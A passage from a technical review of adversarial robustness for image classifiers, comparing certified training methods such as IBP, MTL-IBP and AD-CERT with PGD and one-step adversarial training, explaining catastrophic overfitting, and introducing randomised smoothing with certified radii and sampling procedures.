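Compared with PGD training, certified training on photographs lowers clean accuracy more than accuracy under attack. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the MTL-IBP network is 4.7 points below the PGD-trained one under attack and 9.9 points below it on clean images. The gaps on TinyImageNet are similar, at 4.7 and 10.8 points. At 8/255, the two networks are level under attack, but the MTL-IBP network's clean accuracy is 24 points lower, a loss that matters most when attacks are rare.

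Certified training can be faster than PGD training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD training took about 18 hours and MTL-IBP about 6. The difference arose because the PGD attack used ten steps from each of three starting points, while the MTL-IBP attack used one step. Certifying the MTL-IBP network took another 16 hours. At 2/255, certification took 75 hours.

Mao and colleagues also tested the networks on damaged copies of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. PGD and certified training both helped with local damage such as blur, noise and pixelation, but both did worse than ordinary training when the brightness or contrast of the whole picture changed. Certified training had no general advantage on images outside the perturbation ball.

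### Where certified networks match or beat PGD training

On MNIST at 0.3, all six certified methods gave higher accuracy under attack than PGD training. Three of them (TAPS, MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP) also have certified accuracy above the PGD-trained network's 93.83% under attack, so they are more robust than that network on this test set, whatever attacks appear in future. The margin is only 7 to 12 pictures in 10,000, though, and TAPS's certified accuracy varied by about 0.11 points, or 11 pictures, over three training runs. EDAC's 95.02% is higher than any of the certified networks' figures but is only an upper bound.

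On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SABR and MTL-IBP lead PGD training by 0.18 and 0.09 points under attack. Their certified accuracies are below 35.93%, so certification does not prove this lead. The lead also depends on a weak PGD baseline. EDAC reached 42.48% with the same architecture and number of passes, and Melis and colleagues reached 42.55% under AutoAttack with plain PGD training. They trained a CNN7 for 30 passes instead of 240, with a different optimiser and a learning rate that rose and then fell. Their clean accuracy was 76.14%, 2.6 points lower than in CTBench.

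The long schedule probably caused robust overfitting. Mao and colleagues took most of it from earlier work on certified training. Certified training needs many passes because the radius has to grow slowly, so giving every method the same schedule put PGD training at a disadvantage. With a more suitable schedule, the PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack at 8/255 is about 6 points higher than that of the certified CNN7s.

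### Splitting the gap at 8/255

The record accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, while the AD-CERT student, a CNN7, has a certified accuracy of 35.84%. We can use the well-trained PGD network to split this 37.9-point gap into parts. All three networks in the table were tested with AutoAttack.

| Network | Training images | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
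|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 and 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% | No result |
| CNN7, PGD training for 30 passes | CIFAR-10 | 76.14% | 42.55% | No result |
| CNN7, AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The two adversarially trained networks differ by about 31.2 points. The PGD-trained CNN7 and the AD-CERT one differ by another 5.9 under the same attack. The last 0.85 points come from images on which AutoAttack found no adversarial example but the verifier could not prove robustness. Loose verifier bounds therefore account for very little of the gap, because AD-CERT trains the network to be easy to verify.

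Clean accuracy falls by 17.5 points from the WideResNet to the PGD-trained CNN7, and by another 22.5 points from that CNN7 to AD-CERT. On the same architecture, the main drawback of certified training at this radius is more errors on unperturbed images.

One could dismiss the 31.2-point gap as an unfair comparison, because the WideResNet is far larger and was trained on thousands of times as many images, and neither advantage is evidence of what a proof is worth. On this view, certifiability lowers robust accuracy by about 6 points and also lowers clean accuracy.

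The opposing view is that having to use a small network is a drawback of certification and should count in the comparison. A user who wants accuracy under attack can choose the WideResNet, but one who wants deterministic proofs for a ReLU network has to choose a network that a verifier can handle. Both users care about what they can obtain, so the full gap matters to them.

The second view is stronger for network size than for training data. Without extra images, the WideResNet-70-16 of 2020 reached 57.14%, 14.6 points above the PGD-trained CNN7. The remaining 16.6 points came mostly from extra images and partly from a still larger network and a better training procedure. Extra images don't make a network of a given size harder to verify, so certified training could use them too, although it might gain less.

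Certified networks are harder to scale up, because interval bounds loosen with depth and verification slows as networks grow. Kaulen and colleagues tried CNN7s with half and twice the usual width, a shallower CNN5 and a deeper CNN9 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The wide CNN7 did very well, but some methods did best with the ordinary CNN7 or even the CNN5. Their 300-second time limit may have favoured the smaller networks. Still, certified training does not show the steady gains from size that adversarial training does.

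The 5.9-point gap between the PGD-trained and certified networks is also specific to CNN7. It could be larger or smaller on the WideResNet, and measuring it there would require a certified network of that size.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

Comparing one network from each method is not enough, because certified methods have settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. If one network has 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy and another has 75% and 62%, neither is better on both measures. A network with 74% and 61% is worse than the second on both. The networks left after removing every network that is worse than another on both measures form a Pareto front.

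Kaulen and colleagues compared four certified methods by their Pareto fronts. For each method and setting, they ran three automatic searches of 100 training runs each, varying up to 14 hyperparameters together, including the learning rate, the training radius and the balance between losses. The searches estimated certified accuracy with bounds that were quick to compute, because complete verification of every network would have taken too long. They then ran α,β-CROWN on a selection of networks from each front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

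The table compares some of the resulting networks with those in CTBench. Each entry gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Method | CTBench | Pareto search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60%, 57.11% | 76.33%, 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82%, 64.41% | 79.87%, 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51%, 35.28% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
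| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28%, 35.41% | 54.18%, 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58%, 20.96% | 42.10%, 27.42% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97%, 27.73% | 39.75%, 30.67% |

Some methods had clearly been under-tuned in CTBench, even though it was designed to tune them fairly. IBP and CROWN-IBP did better with more weight on the ordinary loss, especially early in training. Mao and colleagues had capped that weight at 30%, while the new search had no cap. Not all of CROWN-IBP's gain on CIFAR-10 came from tuning, because Kaulen and colleagues also dropped a shortcut that CTBench uses to save computation.

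These results weaken some recent claims of progress. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with the CTBench figures and reported that it had the best certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, at 28.19% with 40.06% clean accuracy. One of the SABR networks from the Pareto search is better on both measures, with 28.86% certified and 40.61% clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP reaches 30.67% certified accuracy. AD-CERT had much less tuning and might improve with a similar search. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its certified accuracy of 65.08% is still slightly above the best from the search.

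The search may also have dropped better networks because the low-compute bounds it used underestimated them. Among the MTL-IBP networks that reached the final stage at 2/255, the ranking by these bounds had a correlation of only 0.33 with the ranking by complete verification.

These fronts also do not compare certified training with adversarial training. Kaulen and colleagues deliberately excluded networks with very low certified accuracy, including those trained with SABR and MTL-IBP at settings that reduce these methods to adversarial training. A PGD-trained network has high clean accuracy and almost no certified accuracy, so it would sit at the far end of the front however well it resisted attacks. A fuller comparison would need accuracy under attack as a third measure.

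### Little progress at 8/255

At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front, and the differences between them were small. The original IBP paper certified 32.04% of CIFAR-10 images in 2018. A well-tuned IBP network now certifies 35.35%, and AD-CERT certifies 35.84%. Most of the gain over eight years has come from training IBP better, and less than half a point has come from newer losses. Certified accuracy at 2/255 has risen much more, from 50.02% to 65.08%. SortNet, which is built from a different kind of unit, certifies 40.39% at 8/255, so the limit seems to apply to ReLU networks trained with interval bounds and not to certification in general.

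The certified methods also tend to fail on the same images, so changing the loss does little to help with the hard ones. Mao and colleagues used MN-BaB to check their six certified networks on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. It could not certify 5,206 of the images for any network, and it certified 2,268 for all six. If the networks' failures had been independent, about 766 images would have failed on all six and 18 would have passed on all six.

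### Tuning on the test set

Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on the test images, a common practice in certified training that they call "clearly problematic". Test images are supposed to measure how well a network handles images that played no part in its design. If researchers try many settings and keep the one that scores highest on the test images, part of that score is due to luck.

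With 10,000 test images and a true accuracy of 35%, measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If 100 equally good networks made independent errors, the best of them would score about 1.2 points above its true accuracy. The real inflation from this source should be smaller, since certified networks tend to fail on the same images. Random variation between training runs inflates the best score further.

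To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10. They chose the settings using a held-out 20% of the training images and evaluated the resulting networks on the test set. The new fronts were worse everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They concluded that earlier evaluations had substantially overestimated performance. However, some of the drop may come from training on fewer images, since they do not report retraining the chosen networks on the full training set.

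Tuning on the test set makes the percentage a poor forecast for new images, although each certificate still holds for its own image. Such tuning may also favour certified training in comparisons such as CTBench, because certified methods have more settings to search than PGD training.

### Time limits

Verification takes long enough to discourage careful tuning. For the MTL-IBP networks selected at 2/255, it took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours, and cut the time for SABR from 1,585 hours to 227. The shorter limit was enough to identify nearly the same set of best networks on CIFAR-10, but TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds.

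The shorter limit is suitable for choosing between networks, but not for reporting their final certified accuracy, which still rises with a longer one.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

The choice of verifier can reverse the ranking of two networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval bounds alone certify 54.22% of images for the IBP-trained network in CTBench and 0.62% for the MTL-IBP one, while MN-BaB certifies 55.99% and 64.41% respectively. Two complete verifiers are much less likely to disagree. When Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, their results differed on only 15 of the 10,000 images at 2/255.

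A comparison between adversarially trained and certified networks therefore needs to state:

- the dataset, norm and radius, including the radius used in training if it differs from the one used in testing;
- the architecture, and any training images beyond the standard set;
- the attack on each network, with its steps and restarts;
- the verifier, its time limit and the number of pictures it was given;
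- clean accuracy, since a network that labels every CIFAR-10 picture "horse" has 10% certified accuracy at any radius;
- how the researchers chose the settings: on which images, for which measure, and after how many training runs.

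## Certified training judged by attack

CTBench tuned its certified networks for certified accuracy and measured accuracy under attack afterwards. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) instead tuned certified training for accuracy under AutoAttack. Certified training then matched or beat PGD training on small networks with ten classes and a large radius, where every method scores low. At the usual radius of 8/255, PGD training stayed ahead. Much of the paper is about a kind of adversarial training that needs less compute but can fail suddenly, a problem that interval bounds can help prevent.

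### Training with a single step

Training with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as long as ordinary training, while a one-step attack doubles it. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revived one-step training by starting FGSM from a random point in the ball. The attack then moves every input value by 1.25 times the radius and returns any value outside the ball to its edge.

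The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 under an attack with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. All four runs used the same general techniques for faster training.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
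| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Wong and colleagues concluded that their one-step method was as effective as PGD training. It matched the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported in 2017, but PGD training with the same speed-ups was 4.6 points better. The method was also fragile, because a larger step brought accuracy under PGD back to zero.

### Catastrophic overfitting

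Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, observed it in a network training on plain FGSM examples at 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

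FGSM is reliable only if the loss is nearly linear across the perturbation ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this linearity by comparing the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random nearby point. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the training data. Tramèr and colleagues had described the same kind of gradient masking in 2017.

Starting from a random point raised the largest radius at which one-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255 in their tests, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. They argued that the random start helps mainly by making the changes to training inputs smaller on average. With early stopping in both cases, plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did almost as well as training with the random start, at 45.35% against 45.60%.

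Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure even in a shallow network, with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, so tiny changes to the image switched many ReLUs on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised the similarity between gradients from 0.08 to 0.71.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at the picture and the random point differ in direction. It prevented the collapse at every radius they tried, up to 32/255, but not robust overfitting. Training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

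### Why interval bounds might help

Interval bounds are another way to keep a network close to linear, because narrower intervals tend to leave fewer unstable units. If a two-class network had no unstable units, one FGSM step would find the exact worst case.

De Palma and colleagues found a matching pattern in adversarially trained CNN7s, even though none had trained on interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, the average IBP loss was about 3.3 million after one-step training, 213,000 after training with five PGD steps (PGD-5) and 26,000 with ten (PGD-10). The one-step attack was N-FGSM, a 2022 variant that starts from noise of up to twice the radius and doesn't project the result back into the ball. Because this correlation doesn't show that tighter bounds cause robustness, they tested for a causal effect by adding the bounds to the training loss.

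### Exp-IBP and ForwAbs

MTL-IBP, which adds a weighted IBP loss to the attack loss, is hard to use on deep networks because the IBP loss can be enormous at the start. Exp-IBP, another expressive loss, multiplies the two losses instead:

$$L_{\text{Exp-IBP}}=L_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

If the attack loss is 0.5 and the IBP loss is a million, then with α at 0.01, MTL-IBP gives a loss of about 10,000, almost all of it from the bounds, while Exp-IBP gives 0.58. A much smaller α would reduce the MTL-IBP loss at first, but the IBP term would have almost no effect once the bounds had tightened. Exp-IBP responds to proportional changes in the IBP loss, so with α at 0.1, halving the IBP loss lowers the total by about 7%, whether it falls from a million to half a million or from 10 to 5.

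Computing interval bounds takes about as much work as running the network twice. De Palma and colleagues therefore also proposed ForwAbs, a penalty that needs only one run. With W₁ to Wₙ for the weights of the n layers, it computes

$$w_1=2\epsilon\,|W_1|\mathbf 1,\qquad w_k=|W_k|\,w_{k-1},\qquad L_{\text{ForwAbs}}=L_{\text{attack}}+\lambda\sum_i (w_n)_i,$$

where **1** is a vector of ones and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each w is an upper limit on the width of the intervals after a layer. IBP also takes account of the ReLUs, which can narrow an interval but never widen it, while ForwAbs ignores them.

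In the earlier example, y = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) with x between −1 and 1, the true range of y has a width of 1, and IBP gives a width of 2. ForwAbs gives 4, because it adds the widths of the inputs to the two ReLUs, which are 2 each. ForwAbs is therefore too loose to be a useful certificate, but lowering it still pushes the network towards narrower intervals. The sum grows so quickly with depth that the best values of λ ranged from about 10⁻⁸ down to 10⁻²⁴.

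### Preventing the collapse

De Palma and colleagues first added each of the three terms (MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and ForwAbs) to plain FGSM training on an 18-layer residual network. Each term prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 24/255. FGSM alone collapsed by the third pass at 24/255. The researchers chose these runs by their results on the test images, so the experiment shows only that the terms can prevent this overfitting.

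For the main experiments, they switched to N-FGSM and chose the settings on held-out training images. The table gives each design's IBP loss before training and its average accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 after 30 passes through the data.

| Network | IBP loss at the start | PGD-10 | PGD-5 | Exp-IBP | ForwAbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 15.83% | 12.39% | 13.67% | 12.92% |
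| CNN7 | 870,000 | 16.03% | 13.29% | 14.50% | 14.98% |
| CNN5 | 11,000 | 15.28% | 12.94% | 15.26% | 14.36% |

Exp-IBP improves as the network gets smaller, and on CNN5 it matches PGD-10, partly because PGD-10 does slightly worse on CNN5 than on the larger networks. Exp-IBP took a little less time per pass than PGD-5, and PGD-10 took almost twice as long as PGD-5. Adding ForwAbs to N-FGSM increased the time only a little.

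The remedy was less useful on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, all three terms prevented the collapse in the residual network at 20/255 and above, but lowered average accuracy at smaller radii. ELLE, which encourages linearity directly, did much better on CIFAR-100 at every radius. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, N-FGSM never collapsed without these terms, and adding MTL-IBP made it more prone to collapse at 12/255.

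Earlier certified training apparently benefited from the same effect. Most published networks with expressive losses were trained with a one-step attack. When De Palma and colleagues trained CNN7s with that attack alone, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00% on both MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best published networks that combined the attack with interval bounds reached 94.02% and 36.50%, respectively.

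### Results with a longer schedule

Certified training usually needs more passes, so De Palma and colleagues also trained CNN7s for 160 passes, raising the radius gradually over the first half. They included pure IBP training, which uses no attack. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
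|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| Exp-IBP with N-FGSM | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
| Pure IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

At 8/255, Exp-IBP worked best with α at only 0.005, which is close to plain adversarial training. N-FGSM didn't collapse at this radius, and the interval term added just 0.7 points to its accuracy. Exp-IBP's clean accuracy was 76.30%, close to the 77.07% of PGD-10 and far above the roughly 54% of CNN7s tuned for certificates. But interval bounds certified none of the test images, because tuning for attacks had removed the property that made the network easy to verify.

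Exp-IBP needed much tighter bounds at a radius of 24/255, where α was 0.75. De Palma and colleagues measured 14.79% accuracy under AutoAttack and certified 14.74% with interval bounds alone. Replacing N-FGSM with a five-step PGD attack raised these figures to 16.45% and 16.34%. At this radius, the settings that gave the highest accuracy under attack also produced networks that were easy to certify.

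ForwAbs shows that a regulariser can be useful without producing certificates. At 16/255, it raised the average accuracy of N-FGSM from 7.13% to 17.61%, but the network's IBP loss was still about 77, compared with 2.30 for giving all ten classes equal probability. The bound was far too loose to rule out a collapse, so the improvement probably came from making the network closer to linear.

### How strong is the result at 24/255?

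Interval bounds certified an average of 16.56% of the test images for the pure IBP networks, more than the 15.14% that the PGD-10 networks classified correctly under AutoAttack. The IBP networks were therefore more robust on average, even if AutoAttack missed some adversarial examples. At 16/255, IBP's certified accuracy of 21.62% was also above PGD-10's 21.13% under attack, but that difference is within the variation between runs.

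IBP's advantage as a training method at 24/255 is less certain. PGD-10 reached 16.03% on the same architecture with the shorter schedule, so the longer schedule may have lowered its result. The networks also started from different initial weights. IBP's lead over the higher PGD-10 figure is 0.7 points, down from 1.6. Increasing the number of PGD steps from five to ten added 3.7 points in the long-schedule test, and a stronger training attack might add more.

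The gain under attack also came with a large drop in clean accuracy. The IBP networks classified 23.51% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 39.99% for PGD-10. About 71% of the IBP networks' correct answers stayed correct under AutoAttack, compared with 38% for PGD-10. IBP made the networks' answers stable partly by making them much less informative. The IBP networks' average IBP loss was 2.22, barely below the 2.30 that results from assigning every class equal probability.

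Both methods also scored only a few points above the 10% that a classifier would get on CIFAR-10 by always giving the same answer. Some attacked images no longer match their labels even at a radius of 8/255, and this is a greater risk at 24/255, where the changes can be three times as large. These results are therefore weak evidence about which method would be better for training a usable classifier.

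On CIFAR-100, by contrast, PGD-10 did better than IBP, with 6.15% accuracy under attack and 23.56% clean accuracy, compared with 3.78% and 7.29%. De Palma and colleagues suggest that having more classes worsens the trade-off between tight bounds and accuracy under attack, and they suspect that the residual network lacked the capacity for both on this dataset. A simpler reason why deep networks are difficult is that they start with much looser bounds, as their IBP losses before training show, so training has to change the networks more to make the bounds tight.

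### Work in 2025 and 2026

Later research has mostly focused on certificates or the cause of catastrophic overfitting. De Palma's 2026 distillation method, CC-DIST, was aimed at certificates but also helped against attacks. On TinyImageNet, it raised CC-IBP's average accuracy under AutoAttack from 30.00% to 32.30%. In the run that De Palma compared directly with its teacher, the teacher scored 34.17%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a student scored 36.80% and its teacher 41.62%.

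Researchers still disagree about why one-step training collapses. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links the collapse to a network forgetting features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger hidden in its training data. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drift in the weights. These explanations may be compatible with the loss of local linearity, which describes how the gradient changes but not why training causes this.

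## Randomised smoothing

Interval bounds and branch-and-bound become impractical on large networks because they have to track the attacker's changes through every layer. Randomised smoothing needs only a network's predictions on noisy copies of an image, so it works with networks of any size or design. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used it to certify 49% of full-resolution ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.5, when no other kind of certified defence had worked on that dataset.

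### Voting on noisy copies

Smoothing starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier, and builds a new classifier g from it. To classify a picture, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. With η for the noise, the exact definition is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Each value in the picture gets its own Gaussian noise, drawn at random from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With σ at 0.25, a typical draw moves a value by about 64 brightness levels. The noise across a whole CIFAR-10 picture then has a Euclidean length of about 13.9, so an attacker's change of length 0.5 makes little difference to the collection of noisy copies.

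An ordinary network does badly on these noisy copies because its training pictures had no noise. Cohen and colleagues therefore add the same level of noise to the base classifier's training pictures and keep the original labels.

### The certified radius

Let p be the probability that f gives the winning class on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no change with an L2 length below R can alter the answer of the smoothed classifier, where

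$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58, but if p is only 0.9, R falls to 0.32.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues look for the base classifier that would help the attacker most. When the attacker shifts a picture by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Among all classifiers that give the winning class with probability p before the shift, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the losing side in the direction of the shift. Its vote share after the shift is

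$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In the example where p is 0.99, a shift of 0.25 lowers the vote to 91% and a shift of 0.5 lowers it to 63%. The vote reaches 50% at a shift of 0.58, which is R.

A linear classifier has exactly this flat boundary, so the vote share p alone can't prove robustness beyond R. A smoothed neural network may still be robust beyond R, because the network's boundary is not flat. Earlier smoothing certificates gave smaller radii for the same vote share.

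Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. Lipschitz networks achieve a similar limit through their design, without noise.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
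3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise abstain, which means giving no answer.

If the classifier assigns the candidate class to 99,000 of the 100,000 copies, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 0.57. With 990 out of 1,000 copies, the share is the same, but the bound is about 0.976 and the radius is only 0.49.

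The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error, so the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With α at 0.1% and σ at 0.25, the cap is 0.80 for 10,000 copies, 0.95 for 100,000 and 1.09 for a million. Because extra copies raise the cap so slowly, larger radii need more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show this trade-off.

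| L2 radius | Best σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

### How these figures differ from accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy from smoothing differs in several ways from the figures for an adversarially trained network:

- The certificate covers the smoothed classifier and not the network inside it. An attacker may still be able to fool the base classifier with a change well within the radius.
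- The certificate is about the result of an unlimited vote, while a user has to rely on a limited one. On ImageNet with σ at 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the radius can't change the winning class, but may be able to bring the vote close enough to a tie to cause an abstention.
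- Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Over 10,000 test pictures, that allows for about ten false certificates on average, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy.
- Researchers often certify only some of the test images. Cohen and colleagues used all 10,000 for CIFAR-10 but only 500 for ImageNet, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points.
- Certifying a picture takes thousands of predictions. In 2019 it took 15 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for all 50,000 ImageNet test pictures at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

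With randomised smoothing, predicting an image's class takes less time than certifying the prediction. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet image to predict its class, which took 0.15 seconds per image and gave 65% accuracy. An adversarially trained network, by comparison, needs only one pass per image.

The sampling settings have changed little since 2019. Jung and Szyller also used 100 copies to choose the class and allowed a 0.1% chance of error, but they used only 10,000 copies for the estimate. They measured the certified accuracy of their smoothed CIFAR-10 network at an L2 radius of 0.25, so it is not comparable with that of their CROWN-IBP network, which was trained for an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

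### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Smoothing can certify any base classifier, so researchers can train that classifier in whatever way gives the most certificates. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses adversarial training. Its method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier.

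Let F_y be the probability that the base network assigns to the correct class. The attacker looks for the change that makes its average over the noise as low as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\; -\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[F_y(x+\delta+\eta)\big].$$

An earlier attack by Cohen and colleagues averaged the loss, rather than the probability, over the noisy copies, and it was not effective. A case with two classes and two noisy copies shows why. Suppose one change to the picture gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 on both copies, while another gives it 0.99 on one copy and 0.01 on the other. The first change fools the smoothed classifier because the average probability is 0.4, while the second leaves the average at 0.5. But the average loss is 0.92 for the first change and 2.31 for the second, because the logarithm makes the loss very large when the probability is close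 to zero. An attack that maximises the average loss would therefore choose the second change.

During training, Salman and colleagues draw between one and eight noise samples for each image and use them to estimate the gradient at every attack step. They then add the same noise samples to the finished adversarial example and train the model on the resulting noisy copies. With m noise samples and T attack steps, this takes roughly m(T + 1) times as much computation as ordinary training.

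The table compares their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of Cohen and colleagues. Both groups used a 110-layer residual network. The last row adds pre-training on ImageNet and the extra photographs that Carmon and colleagues collected.

| L2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 61% | 43% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
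| SmoothAdv with extra data | 81% | 63% | 37% | 29% | 18% |

SmoothAdv added 15 percentage points to certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, and extra data added another 5. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at that radius rose from 49% to 56%. Each SmoothAdv entry is the best result at its radius among many trained networks, so a single network may not achieve all the figures in a row. Choosing networks by their test results also inflates the figures somewhat.

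SmoothAdv makes networks more robust, not just easier to certify. When Salman and colleagues used their new attack on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy fell below the certified accuracy of networks trained with SmoothAdv.

Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably fewer certificates than SmoothAdv. It teaches the network to resist small changes to an image, whereas smoothing needs the network to classify most heavily noised copies of the image correctly. SmoothAdv trains for this directly, but the training is heuristic, and the guarantees come only from the later vote over noisy copies.

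### From L2 to L-infinity

An L2 certificate also gives an L-infinity certificate, at a smaller radius. If an attacker changes each of d values by at most ε, the Euclidean length of the change is at most

$$\sqrt{\epsilon^2+\dots+\epsilon^2}=\epsilon\sqrt d,$$

so the L-infinity ball of radius ε fits inside the L2 ball of radius ε√d. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. A certificate at 2/255 therefore needs an L2 radius of 0.435, and one at 8/255 needs 1.74.

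At 2/255, Salman and colleagues used SmoothAdv to certify 68.2% of CIFAR-10 test images, with 86.2% clean accuracy. The certified share is about 3 points above the 65.08% that AD-CERT certified deterministically in 2026, and 4 points below the 72.41% accuracy of a PGD-trained CNN7 under AutoAttack. SmoothAdv's clean accuracy is 7 points higher than AD-CERT's. However, its certificates are probabilistic, and the 68.2% comes from the best of all the networks that Salman and colleagues trained, including those trained with extra data.

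Randomised smoothing loses this advantage at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. An L2 radius of 1.75 is just large enough to cover that L-infinity ball, and SmoothAdv certified at most 25% of images there, compared with 35.84% for AD-CERT at 8/255. The table gives the share of noisy copies that must vote for the winning class at each radius.

| σ | Vote needed for 2/255 | Vote needed for 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
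| 0.25 | 95.9% | Beyond the cap for 100,000 copies |
| 0.5 | 80.8% | 99.97% |
| 1.0 | 66.8% | 95.9% |

Certifying four times the radius with the same share of votes requires four times the noise. At σ = 1.0, the standard deviation of the noise equals the full range from black to white, and few networks can correctly classify 95.9% of the copies of an image with that much noise added.

Much of the robustness within an L2 radius of 1.74 is unnecessary against an L-infinity attacker limited to 8/255. The L2 ball encloses the L-infinity ball, touching it only at the corners, and in 3,072 dimensions has about 10^966 times its volume. An attacker with the L2 budget can turn a black pixel white, while the L-infinity attacker can change each of the pixel's colour values by only eight levels.

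The conversion requires a larger L2 radius for larger images, because √d grows with resolution. A 224 by 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so covering RobustBench's ImageNet radius of 4/255 requires an L2 radius of about 6.1, twice the largest in Cohen and colleagues' table. Larger images tolerate more noise before they become unrecognisable, which partly offsets this.

### Removing the noise before classifying

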